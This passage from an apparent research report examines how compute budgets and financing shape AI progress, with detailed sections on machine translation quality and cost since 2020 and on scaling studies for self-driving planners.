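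Finance may be the more serious constraint. Epoch AI calculated that capital spending by the same five companies was growing about 70% a year, while cash from their operations was growing 23%. On those trends, spending would overtake cash around the third quarter of 2026. Advisor Perspectives (2026), a publication for investment advisers, reported that this had already happened in the second quarter. The Next Web (2026) reported that Amazon had $1.2 billion in cash left after investment in the year to March, down from about $26 billion a year earlier. All five companies remain profitable, but to keep increasing investment at this rate they will have to use savings, borrow or sell shares.

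Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026) argues that lenders are willing to finance AI compute, at least in the near term. Its example is Anthropic, which announced a $50 billion building programme when its annualised revenue was below $9 billion. Investors committed nearly $50 billion in debt: $34.5 billion for chips and about $15.2 billion for five data centres. Companies set up for the purpose borrow the money, own the equipment and lease it out, and the lease payments repay the lenders.

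Other companies guarantee most of this debt. Broadcom, which helps supply the chips, promised to cover most losses on $30 billion of the chip debt if Anthropic stops paying, and Google supports the data centre leases. Lenders accepted 5.75% interest on the largest guaranteed portion of the chip debt but wanted 8.5% on the $4.5 billion that has no guarantee and would be repaid last. The case is good evidence that a fast-growing laboratory can borrow far beyond its current means, but weaker evidence that such borrowing can continue through a downturn, because Broadcom and Google also profit from the boom and might find their guarantees hardest to honour when lenders needed them.

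### What a compute slowdown would do to progress

If training budgets stopped growing while chips and algorithms kept improving at the rates in the breakdown above, effective compute would grow about threefold a year instead of ninefold. On a logarithmic scale, that is about half the former pace, close to the result from the scaling law that Thompson used in 2025.

The slowdown would be worse if 88% of algorithmic progress depends on scale, because algorithmic gains would also shrink once only better chips were adding to compute. If the part that depends on scale slowed in proportion to the growth in compute, effective compute would grow only about 1.9 times a year, or a little over a quarter of the former pace. This calculation is rough, but it shows why it matters whether algorithms can improve without larger training runs. Effective compute would keep growing in either case, and You likewise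 expects no sudden "wall", since even a constant budget would keep adding chips for years.

Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, estimated the delay for software tasks. They used the time horizon measured by METR, an organisation that tests AI systems. This is the length of task, in the time a skilled person would need, that a model completes half of the time. Their argument has three steps:

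1. The time horizon depends on training compute multiplied by algorithmic efficiency.
2. Algorithms improve through experiments, which also need compute. Because new ideas get harder to find, steady algorithmic progress requires steadily growing compute for experiments.
3. Both compute and the time horizon grew exponentially from 2019 to 2025. Together with the first two steps, this implies that the growth rate of the time horizon is proportional to that of compute. If one halves, so does the other.

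The researchers then applied OpenAI's projection of its computing budget, in which growth stays near the past trend until about 2028 and then slows. Models would reach month-long tasks in 2033 instead of 2029. If they had to succeed 80% of the time instead of half, the delay would be seven years, because they would reach the stricter standard later and more of the remaining progress would fall in the period of slow growth.

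As a check, Whitfill and colleagues compared models of different sizes within two families, Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5, whose members share the same algorithms. The time horizon rose with compute at a similar rate in both, though it levelled off somewhat among the largest models. They did not consider two families decisive evidence. Their model also assumes that compute is what limits research. If AI systems could speed up the search for better algorithms without more compute for experiments, the delays would be shorter.

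The dates are probably too late, because they assume that the time horizon doubles every seven months, and METR has since measured much faster growth. Unless compute growth also sped up, this is hard to reconcile with a strictly proportional link between compute growth and time-horizon growth.

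## Machine translation since 2020: quality, computing and cost

Machine translation kept improving after 2020, and the price of compute does not seem to have held it back. General-purpose models, which had much larger training budgets, took over from dedicated translation systems. Small specialist models then came close to matching their quality on everyday text. Progress looks slow mainly on older tests, where the best systems have little room left to improve.

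### What a larger translation network bought

In 2021, researchers at Google ran the kind of controlled experiment that the MIT group's survey lacked. Ghorbani, Firat and colleagues (2021), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Machine Translation*, trained 95 networks on about 2.2 billion pairs of English and German sentences. They varied the number of layers from 2 to 64, both in the encoder, which reads the source sentence, and in the decoder, which writes the translation. The loss on test sentences followed this formula:

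loss = k × (E₀/E)^a × (D₀/D)^b + L

E and D are the numbers of parameters in the encoder and decoder, and E₀ and D₀ are the same numbers for a standard network with six layers in each. The exponents a and b describe how quickly the loss falls as each part grows. L is the irreducible loss, which the MIT group's formula left out, and k is the part of the standard network's loss that adding parameters could remove. The researchers fitted the formula to networks in which only the encoder or only the decoder grew. Its predictions then accounted for 99.8% of the variation in loss among networks in which both grew.

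On every test, enlarging the decoder helped more than enlarging the encoder. Suppose, as an invented example, that the encoder's exponent a is 0.2 and the decoder's exponent b is 0.3. Doubling the encoder then removes 13% of the reducible loss, doubling the decoder removes 19%, and doubling both removes 29%. The best split of a fixed number of parameters is proportional to the exponents, so 40% would go to the encoder and 60% to the decoder. Translation services tended to put more parameters in the encoder because a small decoder responds faster, which gave up some quality to save time and inference compute.

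Lower loss did not always mean a higher BLEU score. The result depended on whether the source text or the reference was the original writing. When the reference was the original and the source text was a translation of it, larger networks had both lower loss and higher BLEU scores. When the source text was the original and the reference was a translation of it, loss kept falling as networks grew, but BLEU stopped rising beyond a certain size.

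The second case matters to users because they mostly want to translate original writing. The reference translations may explain the result. Translators tend to write more simply and with less variety than other authors, so a reference in that style may give no credit for more natural wording. The larger networks could instead have stopped producing better translations, but the gains on the other test sets suggest that they were still learning to write better. A company that judged its networks by BLEU alone would have seen little reason to pay for larger ones.

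### How general-purpose models took over

By 2024, the best systems in the annual WMT competition were general-purpose language models. Kocmi, Avramidis and colleagues (2024), in *Findings of the WMT24 General Machine Translation Shared Task*, reported that Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet won nine language pairs. Human translations were in the top group for seven of 11 pairs, and in the other four, raters placed at least one machine above the human version. The best English-to-Spanish output was close to flawless. In Toral's careful comparison of the 2019 systems, machines did no better than tie with people, and only in one translation direction.

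According to *Findings of the WMT25 General Machine Translation Shared Task* (2025), by Kocmi, Artemova and colleagues, the organisers made the next competition harder by selecting texts that are difficult to translate by machine and supplying whole documents instead of separate sentences. They evaluated 60 systems across 30 language pairs and had people rate the output for half of the pairs. Lara Translate's *Gemini vs GPT for translation in 2026* (2026), a blog post from a company that sells translation software, reports that Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro reached the top group in 14 of the 16 pairs the post counts as human-rated.

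Dranch (2025), one of the competition's co-authors, noted in a summary titled *WMT 2025 Machine Translation Benchmark* that the older translation services Google Translate, DeepL and Yandex scored below large language models on every task. Google's general-purpose model therefore beat Google Translate. A free service that handles huge volumes has to be fast and cheap, so its quality is a poor guide to what the technology can do.

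This is an example of the shared-cost argument. Companies paid for Gemini and Claude because people use them for programming, writing and many other tasks, and translation improved too. Most specialist translation systems now also start from such models. Cohere, a Canadian AI company, built its latest translation model on a general one, and its researchers say the field has almost completely moved to large language models.

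The change also led people to expect more from a translation. A general-purpose model can follow instructions to write formally, use a client's glossary or leave the code in a web page intact. WMT (2026) said in its plan for the 2026 competition that it would count a failure to follow such instructions as a translation error. BLEU scores on news sentences cannot measure these abilities.

### What human ratings show in 2026

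The 2026 competition covers 23 language pairs and relies on a new form of human evaluation, in which raters see competing translations of the same text side by side. The organisers decided not to publish early results from automatic scoring. In *Preliminary Ranking of WMT25 General Machine Translation Systems* (2025), they had warned that such scores may favour systems that generate several translations and use a similar automatic score to pick one.

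The WMT competition no longer offers an independent human translation to compare machines with, so measuring how far they still are from good human work requires other evidence. Many language pairs have no human reference translation, and WMT says the existing references are machine output that people corrected or software selected.

*North Small Translate* (Kocmi, Bérard and colleagues, 2026), the paper on Cohere's new model, reports a test of how much harder the WMT competition has become. People marked the errors that a single strong system made on WMT texts from 2024 and 2026, and found at least one major error in 15.8% of the 2024 passages and 24.0% of the 2026 ones. The share rose from 7.6% to 13.9% for English to French, and from 22.9% to 37.1% for English to German. The two groups of raters differed slightly, but a gap of this size is hard to attribute to that alone. Comparing yearly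 scores without allowing for harder texts could therefore make the field look stagnant when it is improving.

A careful person would often avoid the errors that remain. *Last Translation Benchmark* (Zouhar, Bafna and colleagues, 2026) collects 3,456 examples that most leading systems mistranslate. One English sentence reads "The two new nurses share the 100m men's world record." Google Translate, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.6 Sol all used a feminine Czech word for "nurse", although the nurses must be men. Each example's contributor wrote a correct translation and one or more rules describing the mistake to look for.

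The researchers checked translations against these rules using six different language models. They also asked people to rate a sample of 317 examples from 0 to 100, first without seeing the rules and then with them:

| Translator | Examples that pass every rule | Human rating without the rules | Human rating with the rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human contributors | 90–100% | 81.4 | 90.8 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 37–44% | 77.0 | 68.1 |
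| Qwen 3.7 Plus | 10–18% | 63.7 | 52.4 |
| Google Translate | 1–4% | 39.4 | 27.7 |

These pass rates don't measure performance on ordinary text, because the platform accepted an example only if at least eight of ten systems failed it. The human contributors also had an advantage, because they also wrote the rules. The ratings made without the rules are the fairest comparison. In those, the best machine came within five points of people, even on examples chosen because most systems failed them.

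The benchmark also exposed a weakness in automatic evaluation. Without the rules, the same six language models all scored Gemini's output above the human translations. A model that does not detect a trap cannot penalise the resulting mistranslation. Most comparisons of translation systems published in 2026 use language models as judges, so small differences near the top of their scales are not very reliable.

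### How fast quality has risen

Large differences between an older and a newer system are more informative. Cohere's 2025 translation model scores 70.0 out of 100 on the 2026 WMT texts, and its successor scores 83.6, as graded by OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. Google Translate scores 68.2 and DeepL 81.4. WMT released the texts after Cohere had finished the new model, so that model could not have trained on them.

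The newer Cohere model also needs less calculation for each word. Its predecessor used all of its 111 billion parameters for every word. The new model has 218 billion, divided into groups called experts, but uses only 25 billion at a time. This design, known as a mixture of experts, lets a model store more information without a proportional increase in the computing needed to run it.

Much of the improvement came from how Cohere chose its training examples. After its first round of training, the model already translated more than 90% of the documents without a major error, so training it on random text would have helped little. Kocmi and colleagues kept the documents on which an early version failed. One model then marked the mistakes and another corrected them, repeating the process up to ten times. Cohere used the flawed and corrected versions to train its model to prefer the corrected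 ones. Together, the training steps after the first raised the model's score on the 2025 WMT texts from 71.3 to 81.8.

Cohere used human translations only in the first of these steps. It used compute to produce the rest of its examples, running other language models to translate, evaluate and edit text. Compute therefore eased a shortage of good data, but this worked because capable models already existed to make the corrections.

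The Chinese technology company Tencent reports a similar jump between two generations of its specialist models. In *Hy-MT3* (2026), a paper by its Hunyuan team, the largest version's score on the WMT texts rose from 73.0 to 85.6 with no increase in parameters. On 5,000 samples from real use, the share with at least one mistranslation fell from 56.0% to 31.8%, and the share with something missing or added fell from 21.2% to 5.5%. These are a developer's figures for its own product, graded by language models. Even so, gains of this size suggest that a lack of compute has not stalled the field.

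### How large a translation model needs to be

Tencent's paper also gives the most useful comparison of small and large models. It scored translations of the WMT texts in two ways. TransRubric, Tencent's own method, averages two language models that mark errors by type and severity, and GEMBA uses a third language model:

| Model | Kind | TransRubric | GEMBA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.8-Max with reasoning | Large, general | 91.3 | 83.5 |
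| GPT-6.1-Sol with reasoning | Large, general | 89.5 | 81.7 |
| Qwen3.8-Max | Large, general | 86.9 | 81.3 |
| Hy-MT3, 30 billion parameters | Specialist | 85.6 | 81.1 |
| Hy-MT3, 7 billion parameters | Specialist | 81.7 | 79.8 |
| Hy-MT3, 1.8 billion parameters | Specialist | 70.6 | 70.4 |
| Microsoft Translator | Online service | 66.5 | 67.0 |

The specialist model with 7 billion parameters scores almost eight points below GPT-6.1-Sol on the first scale but only two below it on the second. Qwen's scores on the first scale may be too high, because another Qwen model is one of the judges. Zouhar and colleagues found that most of the judges they tested favoured their own translations. On both scales, the smallest model is clearly worse, and most of the benefit of size comes below 7 billion parameters.

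The two smaller specialists allow a rough check on the 2020 exponent. The larger one has 3.9 times the parameters, so it needs about 3.9 times the training compute if both were trained on the same text. Its shortfall from a perfect score is smaller by a factor of 1.6 on TransRubric and 1.5 on GEMBA. This corresponds to an exponent of about 3 or 3.5, so halving the shortfall would take roughly 7 to 12 times the compute. At the MIT group's exponent of 50, it would take a quadrillion times the compute. Two models are far too few to establish a scaling law, and a judge's points are not a natural measure of error. But the gap between the estimates is too large for those problems alone to explain, and it supports the view that BLEU scores did not reflect most of the benefit of larger networks.

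Other comparisons also show that size is only a loose guide to quality. How a model was trained mattered more than its size in Cohere's tests, where Google's Gemma 4 with 31 billion parameters scored 79.5, ahead of GLM 5.2 with 744 billion (76.5) and Nemotron 3 Ultra with 550 billion (67.1).

Large models lead more clearly on difficult material. On a set of long Chinese and English texts that require specialist knowledge, the 7-billion-parameter Hy-MT3 scored 83.9 and GPT-6.1-Sol scored 93.3. Tencent's researchers suggest that larger models can store more facts. On the *Last Translation Benchmark*, the previous generation of Tencent's specialist model passed 2 to 7% of examples, far fewer than Gemini 3.1 Pro. Tencent's WMT scores also exclude translation from English into Ladin, Ligurian and Northern Sámi, three of the smallest languages in the competition, where a small model might do worst.

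Small models also get some of their quality from large ones. WMT has a separate track for models under 20 billion parameters, but its rules let teams use larger models to build them, for example through distillation, in which a small model learns to imitate a larger one's output. If large models had been unaffordable, small ones would probably be worse too.

### What extra computing per translation buys

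A developer can also use more inference compute on each text. Reasoning raised Qwen3.8-Max's score by 4.4 points on TransRubric and 2.2 on GEMBA. Tencent estimates that translating with reasoning takes from several times to more than ten times as much compute as translating without it.

*UvA-MT's Participation in the WMT26 General Translation Shared Task* (Wu, Troshin and colleagues, 2026) describes an even more demanding method. The system writes a series of candidate translations, trying to refine them as it goes, and a language model then compares the candidates two at a time. Comparing every pair takes six comparisons for four candidates and 45 for ten. Cohere's simpler version, in which one model translates, looks for errors and then corrects them, added only 0.8 points to its score.

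More thinking often fails to help because the model does not detect what it has missed. Zouhar and colleagues tested this by showing language models the rules before they translated. The average pass rate rose from 7.3% to 89.8%, but only to 13.0% when the models had to write their own rules first. Some rules nearly gave away the answer, for example by stating which meaning of a word was right. Still, the models could usually produce a good translation once the rules pointed out the difficulty. They had more trouble finding it themselves, and a longer search did not reliably help.

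### Compressing a model

An existing model can also run on less hardware. Gowda, Gaido and colleagues (2026), in *Findings of the WMT 2026 Shared Task on Model Compression*, invited teams to shrink Gemma 3, a general-purpose model with 12 billion parameters, and ran every entry on the same Nvidia H100 chip. The table gives some of the results, with quality for Czech to German on an automatic 0 to 100 scale:

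| Version | Size on disk | Characters per second | Quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 22.7 GiB | 735 | 56.3 |
| 8-bit numbers (Microsoft) | 10.7 GiB | 5,591 | 56.2 |
| 4-bit numbers (Athena Research Center) | 7.1 GiB | 2,816 | 56.1 |
| 4-bit numbers (Microsoft) | 6.0 GiB | 4,890 | 54.9 |
| Half of certain layers removed, then 4-bit (Vicomtech) | 4.3 GiB | 5,475 | 44.3 |
| Weights rebuilt from simpler parts (Tokyo Metropolitan University) | 2.3 GiB | 445 | 27.9 |

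Quantisation stores each parameter in fewer bits. Cutting the original 16 bits per parameter to four reduced the model to between a quarter and a third of its size with little or no loss of quality. Removing parts of the network reduced quality much more, and retraining recovered only some of the loss.

Much of the gain in speed came from better software. On a standard program, the original model ran at 735 characters per second and a basic 4-bit version at 800. Other 4-bit versions ran more than three times as fast on programs designed for serving many users. Comparing them with the original therefore overstates how much speed comes from compression, though a translation service would benefit from both the compression and the software.

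Starting with a better model helped more than any form of compression. Gemma 4, the next generation, has the same 12 billion parameters as Gemma 3. Its 4-bit version scored 58.7 for Czech to German, above the uncompressed Gemma 3, and led by almost seven points for English to Egyptian Arabic. The Latvian company Tilde distilled a specialist model for Czech and German down to 8 billion parameters and 5.3 GiB, and it scored 58.0. In 2020, Thompson and colleagues noted that compression mostly makes inference cheaper and leaves training costs unchanged. That remains true, but these results show that a trained model now needs little hardware to translate well.

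### The cost of a million words

Zouhar and colleagues sent each new example to as many as ten systems, including Google Translate and several of the best language models, and paid an average of $0.20 per thousand translations. The examples average about 20 words, so this comes to roughly $10 per million words. Short texts cost more per word because every request also includes instructions.

Running a small model costs less. At the speeds in the compression task, the original Gemma 3 would take about two and a quarter hours to write a million English words, or about six million characters, and Microsoft's 8-bit version would take about 18 minutes. Assuming an H100 chip rents for $3 an hour, this would cost about $7 with the original and $0.90 with the 8-bit version. A company would pay more in practice because its chips would sometimes be idle.

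The compute behind these prices varies far more than the prices themselves. Tencent estimates the FLOP for a translation as twice the number of active parameters times the number of tokens the model writes. Allowing 1.5 tokens per word gives the following figures for a million words:

| Method | Compute (FLOP) |
|---|---|
| Hy-MT3 with 3 billion of its 30 billion parameters active | 9 × 10^15 |
| A large model that needs 30 times as much | 2.7 × 10^17 |
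| The same large model with reasoning, at ten times as much again | 2.7 × 10^18 |

Even if the last method cost $100 or more, it would be much cheaper than a professional translator, who would earn $100,000 for the job at ten cents a word. For most written text, inference therefore costs too little to determine whether people use machine translation. That cost can matter to a free service with billions of requests, or to a company that wants to translate a large part of the web.

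The MIT group projected the cost of training, which these prices only partly reflect. Developers recover some of that cost from every use of a general-purpose model, not just translation, and they may also sell access below its full cost to win customers. Still, nobody had to spend the quadrillion dollars that the 2020 trend line projected for better translation between English and French.

In the same project, having a reasoning model check the translations cost about $1 per thousand, five times as much as producing them. Human evaluation costs even more, and organisers have to repeat much of it whenever a new model appears, because scores from different groups of raters are not directly comparable.

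### Live speech

Thompson named real-time voice translation as a use for which hardware would not improve fast enough, and computing power still limits its quality. Apple and Google both offer live translation through earphones connected to a phone. These systems have to recognise the words, translate them and speak the result before the conversation moves on.

A phone can run a small translation model fast enough to keep up with speech. Someone who talks at 150 words a minute produces about four tokens a second. To keep pace, a model with 1.8 billion parameters needs about 14 billion FLOP a second, a small part of what a recent phone can do. At four bits per parameter, the model would take up about 0.9 gigabytes. But the smallest Hy-MT3, which is this size, scores about 11 points below the 7-billion-parameter version on TransRubric and about 9 points below it on GEMBA.

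The phone can instead send the speech to a data centre, which can run a much larger model. This removes the memory limit but not the time limit. If a model generates 50 tokens a second and uses 500 tokens for reasoning before it answers, the listener waits ten seconds. Kocmi and colleagues at Cohere left reasoning out of their model partly because they considered such delays prohibitive for everyday translation services. The methods that produce the best written translations are therefore mostly unavailable for conversation, whatever the user is willing to pay, though faster chips would directly reduce the delay.

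Some of the delay comes from word order rather than computing. A German sentence can put its main verb at the end, so a system translating into English, like a human interpreter, must wait for the verb or guess it. Researchers are still working on when a system should wait. The conference programme on Machine Translate's *WMT26* page includes one paper on adjusting this lag and another comparing machine interpreters with human ones.

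Speech recognition errors also carry over into the translation. WMT's spoken test uses machine-made video transcripts that contain errors, but teams have days to translate them, so it measures accuracy without time pressure. Tencent tested a similar problem with text that software had read imperfectly from photographs. Its 30-billion-parameter specialist model scored 45.7 and GPT-6.1-Sol scored 52.0, a wider gap than on most clean text. Larger models may be better at guessing the intended meaning of garbled text. If so, the restrictions on live systems would lower translation quality more when the input contains errors.

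### Small languages

Until recently, machine translation was held back for many less common languages because developers had not trained their models on them. Tencent expanded its models from 38 to 102 languages between two generations. On 64 languages with relatively little data, the average score for translation to and from Chinese rose from 63.9 to 91.5 for the largest version and from 37.8 to 88.4 for the one with 7 billion parameters. Neither version had grown, so the improvement came from changes in training.

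These scores probably overstate the quality. The test sentences have been public since 2022 and could be in the training data. The judges are language models, which tend to be weakest in the same languages as the models they judge. In these languages, poor evaluation can also make translations worse, because developers use the same judges to train their models. When Kocmi and colleagues at Cohere trained their model to score well with an automatic judge, its translations into a few small languages got worse, and they needed another round of training to fix the problem.

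Some languages have so little written text that no choice of training data will be enough. For WMT's Northern Sámi task, one team built a translator from dictionaries and hand-written rules, and another entry combined a language model with explicit knowledge of grammar. Thompson's group had predicted that researchers would return to expert knowledge if compute became too expensive, but in these cases they did so because they lacked data. A larger training budget would not supply the missing text, although a general-purpose model that has learned many related languages can make better use of the little text that exists.

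### Long documents

Many models are bad at translating a whole book chapter at once, although having the full text should help them keep names and style consistent. Cohere joined two English documents into a text of about 9,900 words and had each system translate it all into nine languages. DeepL scored 56.5 and Cohere's new model 48.9. Most of the others scored between 19 and 33, and Cohere's 2025 translation model scored zero.

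Model size made almost no difference. Mistral Large 3, with 675 billion parameters, scored 20.0, and Gemma 4, with 31 billion, scored 19.4. Kocmi and colleagues suspected that DeepL might split long texts into pieces before translating, which takes ordinary programming and very little compute. Cohere's gain over its earlier model also suggests that training can fix much of the problem.

This was a single text, and its length makes quality hard to measure. The automatic score Cohere used cannot process a full document, so the researchers divided each translation into 85 segments and scored them separately. That method can detect a missing paragraph, but it barely reflects whether a character's voice or a technical term stays the same throughout, which makes this consistency hard for developers to improve.

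### Specialised terms

Models now use prescribed terms well when given them. Cohere gave each system a glossary with the text and counted how often the required translation appeared. The rate was 89.7% for Cohere's own model, 92.1% for the much smaller Gemma 4, 47.8% for DeepL and 38.1% for Google Translate. The last two may have scored lower because neither is primarily designed to take such instructions.

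Without a glossary, the model has to recognise that a word is a technical term and know what experts call it in the other language. Tencent's largest specialist translation model still made at least one terminology error in 17.9% of the samples from real use, down from 28.3% for the previous generation. "The Hard Part is Finding the Terms, Not Using Them", by the organisers of WMT's terminology task, summarises their 2026 results in its title.

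More compute helps models translate terms that are common knowledge in a field, because larger models retain more of them. It helps less with vocabulary that belongs to one company or product. For example, the translated names of a new game's characters can't appear in any training data until the company has chosen them. Tencent worked with the makers of the game *Honor of Kings* and trained its model on their texts. In human checks of game translations, Tencent's model made terminology errors in 0.08% of samples, compared with 0.54% for Gemini 3.1 Pro.

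## Self-driving: what more training compute buys

Driving models improve with more training compute, along the same kind of curve as language models. But a model that plans a car's path can be small, and the published experiments on such models used little compute. Developers have found it harder to collect useful driving data, and to make a model that predicts well also drive well.

### How developers build driving models

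The modular design usual in 2020 has separate programs for perception, prediction and planning. Teams can build and test these programs separately, but each program passes on only a summary of what it received. If perception reports a cyclist as a box with a position and a speed, the planner cannot use the fact that the rider is looking over one shoulder. Mistakes in one program also carry over into the next.

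An end-to-end model replaces the three programs with one network that takes in sensor data and produces a path or steering commands. Training adjusts the whole network at once to improve the final path. Naumann, Gu and colleagues (2025), mostly at the chipmaker Nvidia, argue in *Data Scaling Laws for End-to-End Autonomous Driving* that this design shifts much of the effort from integrating software to collecting data. Many systems combine the two designs by keeping recognisable parts for perception and planning but training them together.

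Most of these models are trained to imitate what human drivers did in recorded traffic. Others use reinforcement learning in a simulator. Some developers also train a world model, a network that predicts what will happen next, such as the next frames of the car's video. A world model can provide extra training data or act as a simulator.

Researchers test driving models in two ways. In an open-loop test, the model proposes a path for a recorded drive, and the researchers measure how far it is from the path the human driver took. In a closed-loop test, usually in a simulator, the model's actions change what happens next, so a small mistake can lead to a larger one.

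### Waymo's scaling study

In *Scaling Laws of Motion Forecasting and Planning* (2025), Baniodeh, Goel and colleagues at Waymo used 447,000 hours of recorded driving. The recordings cover 5.6 million miles in cities such as San Francisco and Phoenix, all with a Waymo safety driver at the wheel.

Their models take in a perception system's summary of the past five seconds rather than camera images. The summary covers the positions and speeds of nearby road users, the shape of the road and the state of the traffic lights. The model uses this to predict how eight road users will move over the next 11 seconds. It represents each one's movement as a series of 22 tokens from a fixed list, one every half second, and produces them much as a language model writes a sentence. The loss is higher when the model gave less probability to the movements that followed. The networks are encoder-decoder transformers.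 The team started from the formula that Ghorbani and colleagues had used for translation.

The team set seven compute budgets and trained 84 models, with 0.9 million to 118 million parameters. A budget can pay for a small network that trains on many examples or a larger one that trains on fewer. When the researchers plotted loss against model size for one budget, they got a U-shaped curve, and the bottom of the curve gave the best size. The best number of parameters grew as compute to the power 0.63, and the best number of training examples as compute to the power 0.44:

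| Increase in compute | Best increase in parameters | Best increase in training examples |
|---|---|---|
| 10 times | 4.3 times | 2.8 times |
| 100 times | 18 times | 7.6 times |
| 1,000 times | 78 times | 21 times |

The two increases multiply to slightly more than the increase in compute because both exponents have a margin of error. On a logarithmic scale, the network should grow about 1.5 times as fast as the data. Even so, the best driving model was only about a fiftieth the size of the best language model for the same compute. Baniodeh and colleagues suggest this is because most driving is uneventful, so a model needs a lot of it to learn the less common manoeuvres, and because driving probably requires less stored knowledge than language.

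With the best split at each budget, the loss fell roughly as a power law. But the curve flattened towards the top of the range, and a power law with a floor fitted much better than one without. Part of that floor may come from real unpredictability in how people move. The researchers also suspected causes that a developer could fix, including limited data, heavy overlap between training examples and how little detail the perception system passed on.

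These training runs were small. The paper's details imply that they used from about 10^18 FLOP to somewhat more than 10^20, so the largest took less than a millionth of the compute used for Grok 4. At the price per FLOP of GPT-3's training, it would have cost about $1,000. If a safety driver costs $30 an hour, the wages for the driving that produced the data come to about $13 million. With a thousand times the compute, the largest run would cost roughly $1 million, while 21 times as much driving would cost about $280 million in wages. The real difference is smaller, because the cars also record data while doing other work and because building and running a perception system takes compute too, but for a planner of this kind the driving still costs far more than the compute.

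Observations of other road users may be a cheaper source of data. The team trained some models only on the movements of other road users that Waymo's cars had observed, then tested them on predicting the movements of Waymo's own car. Ten observed miles improved the predictions as much as two or three miles driven by Waymo's staff. The same cars had recorded both, so observed miles from other sources may be less useful.

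### Sampling a small model or running a larger one

A driving model can also use more inference compute by generating many possible futures for the same scene. Baniodeh and colleagues drew between 8 and 1,024 samples from each of three models of different sizes and grouped them into six representative paths. More samples made the predictions more accurate and covered more of the manoeuvres a road user might make.

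If, for example, each sample from a large model takes ten times as much compute as one from a small model, a developer can draw either 100 samples from the small model or ten from the large one with the same compute. In Waymo's tests, small models with many samples competed well with larger ones up to a point, after which further samples added little and a larger model made better use of the same compute. More training compute therefore still helps, but a developer who has to fit the model into a car can recover some of a larger model's quality by drawing more samples from a small one.

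### From better predictions to better driving

To test the driving itself, Baniodeh and colleagues briefly retrained their models to plan for Waymo's car along a given route, then ran them in a simulator for 30 seconds at a time. Ten times a second, the model generated 128 possible paths, and the software chose one close to the consensus for the car to follow. Some simulated road users repeated recorded movements, while others could react to the car. A run counted as a failure if the car caused a collision or covered a much longer or shorter distance than the human driver had.

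Failures fell as training compute rose. Earlier studies had often found that models with good open-loop scores did not drive well in closed-loop tests, but those studies compared models with different designs. Waymo's team changed little except the scale, so its result is better evidence about compute.

The count of failures is only a rough guide to safety, since driving much more cautiously than the human also counted as a failure. Ren observed in *Closed Loop Metrics for Earth Observation* that the count also seemed to flatten at the largest compute budgets. Baniodeh and colleagues cautioned that their range of compute was too narrow to establish a power law for driving performance. Waymo was bolder in a blog post for a general audience, *New Insights for Scaling Laws in Autonomous Driving* (2025), which said the results suggest that more data and compute can improve driving in the real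 world. Waymo inferred this from simulation, as the study included no road tests.

### How much more driving data helps

Naumann and colleagues measured the effect of data on an end-to-end model. They trained it on between 16 and 8,192 hours of driving from more than ten countries. The network took in camera images and predicted the car's path for the next three seconds. The researchers scored it by the distance between the end of that path and the car's real position, and set the largest error to 1. With H as the hours of training data, the error followed this formula:

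error = 0.543 + 1.358 × H^(−0.396)

The 0.543 is a floor that more data cannot lower. Halving the rest takes about 5.8 times as much driving. This is not far above the fourfold increase in examples that Thompson and colleagues had derived as a theoretical minimum. By 8,192 hours, though, almost all of the remaining error was floor, and even unlimited data would have reduced the total by only about 7%. The researchers estimated what smaller gains would take:

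| Further reduction in error | Additional driving | Total, compared with 8,192 hours |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | about 4,000 hours | 1.5 times |
| 3% | about 29,000 hours | 4.5 times |
| 5% | about 273,000 hours | 34 times |

These figures may be too optimistic. When fitted only to the smaller datasets, the curve predicted that about 4,800 hours would be enough to reach an error that actually took 8,192.

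Much of the error floor in the table came from the small size of the network, so the table is weaker support for the MIT forecast than it looks. A larger image-processing component, which raised the total from 18 million to 32 million parameters, let the model reach the same error with about 3,000 hours of driving instead of 8,192. The researchers also limited compute by training the network for 20 passes through the smallest dataset but only two through the largest, so some of the levelling-off may reflect too little training.

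As with the 2020 trend lines, ignoring the error floor would greatly inflate the exponent. Near 8,192 hours, fitting a straight line to the total error would give a data exponent of about 38, compared with about 2.5 for the reducible error.

Combining the Waymo and Nvidia studies gives a rough estimate of how much extra compute reduces a driving model's error. In Waymo's study, ten times the compute went with 2.8 times as many examples. At the rate Nvidia's researchers measured, that much extra data would cut the reducible error by about a third. Halving the reducible error would take about 53 times the compute, which corresponds to a scaling exponent of 5.7. The MIT group's exponent for ImageNet was 9, and the language-model formula that Thompson used in 2025 has one of about 6.5. The two driving studies used different inputs and measured different errors, so the combined estimate is only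 a guide to how steeply compute needs are likely to rise. A driving model with such an exponent would still need about half a million times as much compute to cut its reducible error to a tenth.

### Where the gains level off

Nvidia's researchers also tested their models in a realistic simulator, on two stretches of highway with little traffic, and measured how far the car went before leaving the road. The distance rose with the amount of training data up to 256 hours and then stayed at about one kilometre, although the open-loop error kept falling. Enlarging the planning part of the network did not help.

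They attribute this partly to training by imitation. Human drivers rarely drift out of their lane, so the training data contain few examples of getting back into it, and more hours of good driving add few more. A small error therefore puts the model in a situation that is rare in its training data, where it tends to make a larger error.

Planner design also matters. Holtz, Hanselmann and colleagues (2026), from Mercedes-Benz and the Max Planck Institute for Informatics, compared two types of planner in *What Matters for Scalable and Robust Learning in End-to-End Driving Planners?* A point-estimate planner produces a single path directly. If half the drivers in the training data passed an obstacle on the left and half on the right, such a planner may steer between the two paths, straight at the obstacle. A diffusion planner starts with random noise and refines it into one of the plausible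 paths, so it can pass the obstacle on one side.

The researchers roughly doubled the training data several times and tested both planners on 220 short routes in CARLA, a driving simulator. The point-estimate planner improved more slowly after about 8,000 training scenes. The diffusion planner was slightly worse with little data but kept improving at a steady rate up to the largest dataset. With 8,000 extra scenarios, the team's best model completed 72.7% of the routes successfully, compared with 55.3% without them. It also learned to make way for an emergency vehicle approaching from behind, which it had not done with less data.

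A change that reduced the amount of calculation brought an even larger gain. The network's perception part produced a grid of 10,000 cells showing the car's surroundings from above. Holtz and colleagues cut off the sides of this grid and merged neighbouring cells before passing it to the planner:

| Pieces of the grid passed to the planner | Routes completed successfully | Average open-loop error |
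|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 36.4% | 1.45 m |
| 6,000 | 42.0% | 1.53 m |
| 1,500 | 48.2% | 1.43 m |
| 375 | 57.4% | 1.43 m |
| 240 | 40.9% | 1.73 m |

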